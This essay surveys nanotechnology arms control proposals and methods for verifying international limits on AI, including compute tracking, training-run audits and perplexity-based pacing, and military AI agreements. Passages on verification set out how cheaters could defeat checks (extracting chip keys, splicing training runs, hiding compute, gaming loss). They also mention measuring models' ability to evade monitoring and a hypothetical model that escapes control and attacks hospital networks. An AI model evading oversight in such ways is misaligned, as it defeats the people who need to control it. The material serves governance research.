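The Pentagon spent $374 million on nanotechnology in 2024 and requested $394 million for 2026. The National Science and Technology Council notes that this is more than double the 2016 figure. But *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005) gives a figure of $243 million for 2003, and American prices have risen by about three quarters since then, so the 2026 request would buy roughly as much as the Pentagon was buying in 2003. About 86 per cent of the request is for foundational research, much of which is probably too basic to classify.

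These totals depend on what officials count. Altmann found 36 programmes closely related to nanotechnology in a 423-page budget document from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. Together they had $468 million in 2003, while the official figure for the agency was $101 million. Altmann's total was too high, though it is hard to say by how much, because he could not separate the nanotechnology from the rest of each programme. The document also listed $288 million for classified programmes, more than a tenth of the agency's budget, without explaining what they were. Today American intelligence agencies take part in the national nanotechnology programme, but its budget table has no line for them.

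Outsiders know even less about Russia and China. Altmann found no reliable figures, so he assumed that both spent about the same small share of their military research money on nanotechnology as Britain did. This gave $2 million a year for Russia and $1 million for China. Allowing for errors, he concluded that the United States was spending four to ten times as much as the rest of the world. The estimate was guesswork even then, and it probably no longer holds, since China now publishes more nanotechnology papers than any other country.

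### An hour's head start

Drexler warned in 1986 that a state with self-copying assemblers could quickly build huge numbers of advanced weapons, or wage a kind of germ warfare with tiny machines. He doubted that banning the research would work, because small laboratories in many countries could do it. One of his suggestions was a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, which would destroy its contents if anyone opened it. Scientists could run experiments inside and read the results, but could not take an assembler out.

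In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) explained why such machines might lead to war. Suppose two rivals have equal numbers of assemblers that can copy themselves in 15 minutes, a speed Gubrud thought possible. If one rival starts copying an hour before the other, its stock doubles four times in that hour. It is then ahead by 16 to one, and it keeps that advantage until it begins to run out of materials or energy. Gubrud thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Each government would therefore want to start first, and one that thought itself weaker might start in secret.

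Secrecy would add to the fear. Nobody would have seen the new weapons tested, and some might exist only as designs that a factory could turn into weapons within hours. A nuclear power could not be sure that its missiles would still work, because a rival might have sent in sabotage devices as small as insects. Governments usually tolerate spying in peacetime, but a government that found such devices would not know whether they were meant to watch the missiles or disable them. At sea and in space, where rival forces would mingle, a side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before the other responded.

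Gubrud thought controls would be much easier to set up while nations were at peace. He proposed that governments let each other keep monitoring equipment on their territory, to show that nobody was mass-producing weapons or preparing factories to make them. His own figures weaken this proposal, because if a build-up takes a day, an inspection that finds nothing could be out of date the next day. His political argument was more convincing. Arms control, he wrote, has "no natural constituency other than public anxiety about the danger of war", and people are least anxious in calm years, when governments could achieve the most.

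### Altmann's tests and bans

Altmann mostly set assemblers aside and concentrated on weapons he thought might arrive within about twenty years. In an article, a report and a book published between 2004 and 2006, he applied preventive arms control, an idea from the Cold War. In this approach, researchers study a technology and how armies would use it, judge it against a list of criteria, and design limits and ways to check compliance.

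The first criteria are legal: whether the technology would undermine existing treaties, break the laws of war or help make weapons of mass destruction. Others concern stability, meaning whether it would encourage surprise attacks, start an arms race or spread easily to other countries. The rest concern peacetime harm to people, the environment, political life, and services such as water and electricity.

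An armed robot the size of an insect does badly on nearly all of these. It could act as a landmine without meeting the definition in the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which covers devices that lie in place until someone approaches. It would have trouble telling a soldier from a civilian. A state could hide it near an enemy headquarters before a war, and a murderer could send it under a bedroom door. But Altmann expected only modest gains in explosives and heavy armour, and proposed no limits on them.

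The table summarises the limits he did propose.

| Technology | Proposed rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | No self-contained sensors smaller than 3–5 cm | Site visits with magnifying equipment |
| Guns and ammunition without metal | A ban, or built-in metal patterns that show up on X-rays | Visits to bases, test ranges and factories |
| Small missiles | None below 0.2–0.5 m, except fireworks and rescue lines | Visits to bases, test ranges and factories |
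| Implants and other changes to the body | Ten-year pause on non-medical uses | Surgery records and interviews, if states want checks |
| Larger armed vehicles without a crew | A ban | Looking for weapons from outside, partly by satellite |
| Small robots, including animals with electronics | None below 0.2–0.5 m, with a few exceptions | Site visits, with microscopes for the smallest |
| Space weapons | A ban | Radar and telescopes on Earth, and inspections before launch |
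| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep the treaties and make clear that they cover tiny machines | Existing chemical inspections and a new biological protocol |

Most of these rules cover things a visitor can see. Altmann also considered a weaker rule for crewless vehicles that would require a human to decide when to fire, but admitted that nobody could check compliance because an army could easily change the software.

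Some of the proposals were already nearly too late. In 2005 few armed forces had armed drones, and Altmann thought the United States could still remove the missiles from its own drones. Dozens of countries have armed drones now. In 2013 an American activist published plans for a gun without metal, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The United States had required guns to contain detectable metal since 1988, but such a law is hard to enforce against people who make guns at home.

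### Measuring a robot

Suppose the army puts its tank-finding program into a flying robot 15 centimetres across, and an inspector finds a crate of them at a base. If the treaty bans only armed robots, the inspector must find out whether these are armed. They carry cameras, as the army says, but a soldier might be able to swap a camera for a few grams of explosive in minutes. The inspector could ask for the software, manuals and training records, which may all be secret, and still not know what the army would do in a war.

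Altmann's rule applies to any object that can move about and is smaller than the size limit, whatever its weapons, software or purpose. An inspector can check the size with a ruler, so the army can keep its program secret.

A rule this simple has to cover many harmless things. It applies to civilians as well as armies, from the development stage onwards. Altmann allowed exceptions for exploring other planets, searching dangerous buildings, inspecting narrow pipes and performing surgery, but inspectors would have to check that these robots could not do much else. A pipe robot, for example, might have to draw its power through a cable so that it could not travel far. Inspectors would also visit companies, police forces and biology laboratories, where researchers might be attaching electronics to beetles. The MIT robot would probably be illegal, because its designers want it to pollinate crops,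 which is not one of the exceptions.

Finding the robots would be harder than measuring them. A shoebox could hold several thousand robots a centimetre long, and unlike nerve gas they would leave no chemical traces in the soil. Inspectors would have to look in cupboards and drawers. Managed access works much less well for objects this small, because anything the host covered to protect a secret might also be hiding robots. Altmann thought that looking closely at equipment would largely be enough until robots smaller than a millimetre became practical. He seems right about recognising robots but optimistic about finding them.

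The choice between 0.2 and 0.5 metres also matters more than it did in 2005. Some of the quadcopters that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers use to drop grenades are about 0.35 metres across, so the higher limit would ban them and the lower one would not. Many fold up, so a treaty would have to specify whether to measure them folded or open. Even the lower limit would ban the Black Hornet, a palm-sized helicopter that British soldiers used for reconnaissance in Afghanistan more than a decade ago.

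### What the older treaties cover

The chemical and biological weapons treaties already ban some of the worst possible nanotechnology weapons, because they apply to any poison or germ that a state intends for hostile use, however it is made or delivered. They would cover both a poison in a tiny capsule designed to pass from the blood into the brain and a robot insect built to inject nerve agent. Neither treaty bans a robot insect that carries a small explosive charge instead.

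It is less clear whether the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover a machine that damages cells without poisoning them. The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", so a device that cut or heated part of a cell might not count. Altmann wanted members to agree that any agent smaller than a cell counts as chemical if it damages life processes inside cells. He also wanted the biological treaty to cover partly or wholly artificial microscopic systems that can enter the body. In 2006 its members confirmed that it covers artificially created germs, but there is still some doubt about a machine with no biological parts. For now the gap is theoretical, and the lack of inspectors for ordinary germs is a bigger problem.

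### Why no treaty followed

Governments never opened negotiations on nanotechnology weapons as a class, although some politicians had heard of the problem. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) called on arms control bodies to address it and proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" that Altmann found unconvincing. The German legislator Ibrügger drafted the report *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (2005) for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of allied parliaments but cannot negotiate treaties.

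The most likely explanation is that the threat seemed doubtful. The most frightening weapons did not exist, and most of the real ones were improvements on older equipment. HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2008), a Dutch review of 59 studies of the future, predicted that new weapons would make many old ones obsolete but found it unclear whether this would start an arms race. The American security scholar Kosal (2010) asked in a set of slides whether nanotechnology had any unique strategic value, and distinguished technical reality from "hope" and "horror" hype.

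Defining nanotechnology weapons was also a problem. Some sunscreens and nearly all modern computer chips contain nanotechnology, so a ban on weapons containing it would cover almost every new guided missile. Altmann avoided this by naming particular objects, but that left little reason to put them all in one treaty. Diplomats already discussed space weapons separately, and they later began separate talks on autonomous weapons.

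Inspections would probably have been a serious obstacle if talks had begun. Tiny military robots would look much like civilian ones and could be almost anywhere, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe consider the worst for arms control. Altmann expected armed forces to resist inspections strongly, because secrecy is essential to preparing for war. He concluded that states might eventually have to rely less on their own armies and more on international criminal law. That would be a major change to ask of states in order to control robot insects that no army is known to have.

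The United States, which was far ahead in military nanotechnology, also had little interest in new limits. Altmann argued that it had no close rival and could safely pause, and that its inventions would otherwise reach its enemies. His advice was sensible, but the United States had rejected much milder inspections for biological weapons in 2001 and left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

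Gubrud thought arms control depended on public anxiety, which has since shifted from nanotechnology to AI. He warned in 1997 that advanced AI might create essentially the same dangers even if assemblers never worked, because it could run weapons factories and plan battles without people.

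## Checking limits on AI without exposing models or weapons

Unlike Gubrud's assemblers, powerful AI already exists, and building the strongest models takes equipment that is hard to hide. Developers train them on thousands of specialised chips, which run for months in large buildings and can use as much electricity as a town. Engineers could train the army's tank-finding program, by contrast, on a few dozen chips, copy it to another base in minutes, and change its list of targets with an update. Inspectors therefore have some chance of checking a limit on large training runs, but very little chance of checking a promise not to write software that hunts missile launchers.

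Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of neutron readings that distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. They point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI model will do harm. Most proposals for checking AI therefore start with the chips. The aim is to account for compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, and then find out what its owners did with it.

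*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledges that smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Under its scheme, a state declares its data centres and what it has run in them. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the same data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no secret data centres exist. A state could cheat through a gap in any one of these checks, so the system is only about as reliable as the weakest of them.

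*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods. The table combines the main ones from both.

| Method | What it can show | What it may reveal | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Nobody has gathered enough for a large secret data centre | Where the data centres are | Could start now for new chips | Smuggling, or using older chips |
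| Visiting data centres | The declared chips are still there | Size and layout of the site | Could start now if the host agrees | Moving the work to an undeclared site |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data the chips used | Little, unless someone breaks them | Years away | Exploiting or planting a flaw |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Possibly the model and its data | Years away | Disguising the traffic |
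| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Patterns of use | Years away | Hiding a job within the margin of error |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the declared work happened | One yes or no answer per sample | Needs a facility both sides trust | Faking records that pass the test |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon | Using a small, loyal team |
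| Spying | Any kind of violation | Whatever the spies find | Already happens | Counter-intelligence |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for secret buildings, because few factories can make the chips. Inspectors would count the existing stock, install cameras and monitor new chips as they leave the factory. Inspections might have to cover fairly small data centres, since developers are increasingly able to train one model across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

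A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could use it in another device to send the replies after the chip had left the country.

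A list of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This is only partly reassuring, because data centres are full of delicate equipment and, unlike missile silos, are not built to survive an attack.

Satellites could miss an underground or underwater data centre, but building one would require specialised contractors, so more people would know about it.

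### Watching what the chips do

The most direct way to learn what a chip has done is to have it keep a record. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could log each job and sign the log. Another feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let two parties feed encrypted information to a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's information. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety tests on a model without exposing it.

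These features were good enough for a pilot between friendly organisations, but a hostile government would try much harder to break them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology in 2024. Hardware faults usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust features designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust features designed by Huawei.

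Some proposals would go further by making chips stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. This would enforce a treaty as well as check compliance, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine a simple device more easily than an advanced chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The method does not try to find hidden chips.

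Power meters are simpler still, but their readings are hard to interpret. A chip may do anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the useful work it is capable of, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the program. An inspector who sees a high electricity bill cannot tell whether the program is inefficient or a secret one is running alongside it. If the accounts for a data centre with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 10 per cent, the owner could hide the work of 10,000 chips, which is enough to train a large model.

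### Re-running part of a training run

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, using ordinary text and no weapons data. Every 2.4 hours during training, the company saved a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. These copies divide the run into 1,000 segments.

Before the inspectors choose what to check, the company commits to its records by giving them cryptographic hashes of its training data, programs and saved copies of the model. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code or to work out the file from its code. The company adds random characters to each file before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess. The inspectors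 learn nothing about the model from the hashes, but they would notice if the company later changed its records.

The inspectors pick segments at random, and the company takes the files for those segments to a sealed facility. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the chips so that the company cannot rig them, and the company controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. A computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training for each segment, and compares the result with the copy the company saved at the end of that segment. Chips introduce small random differences, so the comparison must allow for some error. The inspectors see only "match" or "no match".

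If 100 of the 1,000 segments are false, the first check has a 900 in 1,000 chance of missing them, the second 899 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the first 30 of these fractions gives about 4 per cent, so 30 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching the company. The table gives the chance of finding at least one false segment, assuming the test recognises every false segment it checks.

| False segments in 1,000 | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
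|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |

A sealed facility with 1,000 similar chips would need a day to check each segment, so 30 checks would take a month and 300 would take ten months.

The bottom row matters because a cheat may need only one false segment. The cheat could join the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another, and every segment except the join would match. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need less computing on all the segments, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights or checking that the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on last. Researchers have tested these methods only on a limited scale. Shuffling the training data, the standard defence, also does not work when a model generates its own data as it learns, as is common in reinforcement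 learning, where developers reward a model for good answers.

A cheat could also write a training program that outputs prepared results instead of training a model, so someone has to examine the program. A match shows only that the declared run took place, so software in the facility still has to scan for weapons data, and other checks have to show that the 10,000 chips had no time for a second, secret run.

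Thirty yes or no answers reveal almost nothing about a model with billions of weights. The facility is the greater worry because it has to hold part of the training data and complete copies of the model, whereas a zero-knowledge warhead test never records the secret. Britain and Norway struggled to build even a simple box that both could trust, and a modern AI chip, with tens of billions of transistors, would probably be harder to trust.

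### Asking the staff

Large projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private, which would make it harder for a government to silence an employee unnoticed. Inspectors could also show employees part of the employer's declaration and ask whether it was true. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree on a narrow set of questions beforehand.

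However, a large staff does not guarantee that a secret programme will be exposed. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme kept its civilian side hidden for about 16 years, until Pasechnik defected. A state could also give the secret part of an AI project to a few trusted people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the engineering.

Interviews and visits could nevertheless begin long before the more technical methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals still depend on methods such as on-chip metering and proof of compliant training, which nobody has yet made reliable enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing this kind of research could also give evaders a guide.

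The methods would also have to improve over the life of an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause work on the most advanced AI while their stocks of compute keep growing. Each year, a country that secretly broke the pause could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. In the model, cooperation can last only while each country gains at least as much from the deal as it costs to monitor well enough to deter cheating. Verified safety research by both sides extends that period to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend on many assumptions, but the argument that growing compute limits how long a pause can last seems sound.

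### Inside a classified data centre

A company's data centre holds mainly two kinds of secrets, its models and its customers' data. A military data centre might use the same set of chips to simulate nuclear weapons, break codes and analyse satellite pictures. The existence of some of these projects may itself be secret, so even an honest declaration of what the chips did could be damaging.

Inspectors could in principle check a physics simulation as they would a training run, by rerunning the work between two saved copies. But a weapons laboratory would have to take its bomb calculations to a facility that its rival had helped to equip. The American law on Restricted Data might forbid this, and officials would probably refuse even if lawyers decided that using a sealed room did not count as sharing data. They would be just as reluctant to let anyone attach devices to the cables.

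Asking the staff would also work badly, because everyone in the building has a security clearance and could go to prison for talking. In a special access programme, only a few people know enough to report a violation.

If an agreement left out classified sites, a state could cheat there. Negotiators might do better to limit how many chips each classified site can have and let inspectors count them at the gate, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of missile plants. The inspectors would learn how much computing power the armed forces had, but not what it was for. They would also have to be sure that chips could not enter any other way.

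Another option is to limit how the chips are connected. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out only a little text. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring but not the programs, and the host could cover screens and labels during the inspection. The site could still run a large model but would be poorly suited to training one.

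The rule would weaken if engineers found ways to train models with less communication, which they are trying to do anyway. 128 chips are also more than enough to train the army's tank-finder, or to adapt a large model that a company trained elsewhere. Inspectors might therefore be able to say that nobody trained a giant model at the site, but not that nobody made a weapon there.

Baker and colleagues also give the example of a rule restricting large models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the weapons data in their training. But software would need examples of weapons data to search for it, so at least one side would have to supply them, and the most useful examples would probably be secret.

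### OpenAI and Anthropic compare perplexity

Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. A 2023 US order, since revoked, used that number as its main threshold for reporting a training run to the government, so a treaty with the same threshold would miss most of that year's Claude models.

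On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it always gave the correct token a probability of a half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A probability of a quarter would make it 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

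Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor their models. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called for agreed limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

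Publishing the figures let competitors see how well OpenAI was doing, a drawback Pachocki accepted. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own record, which goes back to its first Claude model and includes three models it had not released. The two rivals had each revealed something they normally keep secret, without a treaty or an inspector. This was a useful step, but outsiders cannot check either company's figures.

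Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which accompanied Anthropic's figures, welcomed the idea but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. One is that researchers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it leaves out whatever the model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

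Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse at almost no cost, while keeping the model just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended.

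Even honest figures can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss per token of 1.2, while a model that splits it into two tokens has a loss per token of 0.6. Measuring loss per letter would fix this. The companies would also need a common test that none of them had trained on, perhaps kept in a sealed facility.

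Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other proposals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between tasks such as serving customers and developing more capable models, and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. Their proposal would then cap the share used for development. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add others, including the finished model's overall ability and how well it can evade monitoring.

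A government would find these measures harder to accept for its own military models. A rival would learn how good a model was from its overall score, and might learn from its score for evading monitoring whether the armed forces could control it.

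## What states have agreed to tell each other about military AI

Governments have told each other much less about military AI than OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their models in two weeks. They have mostly promised to behave in certain ways, and rivals cannot check whether they do. A few of these promises also provide some information, usually about procedures and rarely about particular weapons.

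### Rules on paper

The most detailed published rules are probably American. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and a similar group must approve it again before the military fields it. They must be satisfied, for example, that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will break off the attack or ask an operator for instructions. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, including supervised ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

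The army's tank-finding program would need this approval once an update let it choose targets itself, but not while it only picked out tanks for a soldier to choose from. A Chinese officer can read all this online, but cannot learn which weapons the officials have approved. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the officials were considering any.

The Chinese officer also can't assume that the Pentagon always follows the procedure. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth set up in January 2026 could presumably waive it too. A December 2024 law requires yearly reports to Congress on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, so a few legislators should know more than the officer.

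Britain published its own rules for military AI in November 2024. China has issued position papers on the subject but does not seem to have published comparable rules for its armed forces.

### Legal reviews that stay secret

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges more than 170 member states to check whether each new weapon they develop or buy would break international law. The United States never joined, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Lawyers who carry out these reviews ask, for example, whether a weapon causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets without hitting everyone nearby.

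A state does not have to publish the result of a legal review of a weapon, or even disclose that it carried one out. Researchers know of regular review procedures in only a small minority of the member states. The US Army did publish a review of a combat shotgun in 1997. Its lawyers were answering an old argument, since Germany had protested in 1918 that American shotguns were illegal, and they revealed no secrets because how a shotgun works was already common knowledge.

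A review of the tank-finder would be harder to publish, because the system's legality depends partly on error rates that the army keeps secret. The army could publish only the conclusion, but readers could not judge whether the lawyers had asked the right questions.

If the army replaces the tank-finder's model every few months, someone also has to decide whether each update makes the system a new weapon that needs another review. States have not agreed on how to make that decision, and Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves little time to decide.

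### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague. The United States launched its own Political Declaration there and revised it that November. States that endorse the declaration agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, test each system for its intended purpose, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. None of the documents in the table is legally binding, and Russia has not endorsed any of them.

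| Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | yes | no |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | yes | no |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit | no | no |

The states that endorsed the Political Declaration also promised to release appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. The signatories at A Coruña, Spain, agreed to share information about their national oversight when consistent with national security, an exception that could cover almost anything in this field.

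Eighty-five countries attended the Spanish summit, and 35 of them, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed its 20 principles. Some delegates said so few signed because strained relations between Washington and its European allies made other governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits on military AI but do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move fast.

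The summits may still help allies. Armies that fight together need to know how far they can rely on each other's software, and comparing procedures is a sensible way to start. But the states that signed in 2026 mostly trusted each other already, and the two states whose suspicions matter most did not sign.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first draft of the American declaration included a promise to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The final version left it out. The promise reappeared in the Seoul document of 2024, which China did not endorse.

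Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement China had made with the United States. The promise is narrower than the Seoul document's because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. If a warning system used AI to combine satellite and radar data and falsely reported incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still be making a human decision, and the Lima statement would not have prevented the mistake.

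Neither government revealed anything about its command systems, and neither is known to have wanted a computer to make the decision, so they gave up very little by making the statement. It is probably most useful inside the two governments, where an official who opposes more automation can now cite the president's commitment.

### A channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks focused on military uses, but the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

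This time trade negotiators did most of the coordinating. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, they would probably steer the talks towards matters such as export controls, but they met more often and more reliably than other officials. They held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

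At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a second session for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses Trump's term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside it, uses only "AI".

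Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. His description seems to fit an accident at an AI company better than a drone firing on a ship, though it might cover both. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

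Even a vague channel could help in some cases. If a Chinese company lost control of a model and the model began breaking into American hospital networks, the Chinese government could explain that this was not an attack. It would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and perhaps describe the model well enough for Americans to stop it. The US government would then have to decide whether to believe it, since a government behind a real attack could send the same message. Regular contact might make that judgement easier, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

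It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to move the dialogue forward (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting he described a different result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

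This goes further than the Lima statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But the specific wording comes from a television interview, and more than a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A single drone strike might not count as major. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a day is involved in every decision but may not have looked closely at any of them.

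### Talks between the two militaries

The armed forces hold their own talks, which are older and more specific. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss faster ways to communicate in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well each had followed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026). Public accounts of the two meetings do not mention AI, but the rules would matter if an uncrewed boat met a Chinese destroyer.

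Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They were still negotiating it in mid-November. Disagreements inside the American administration had slowed the work, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

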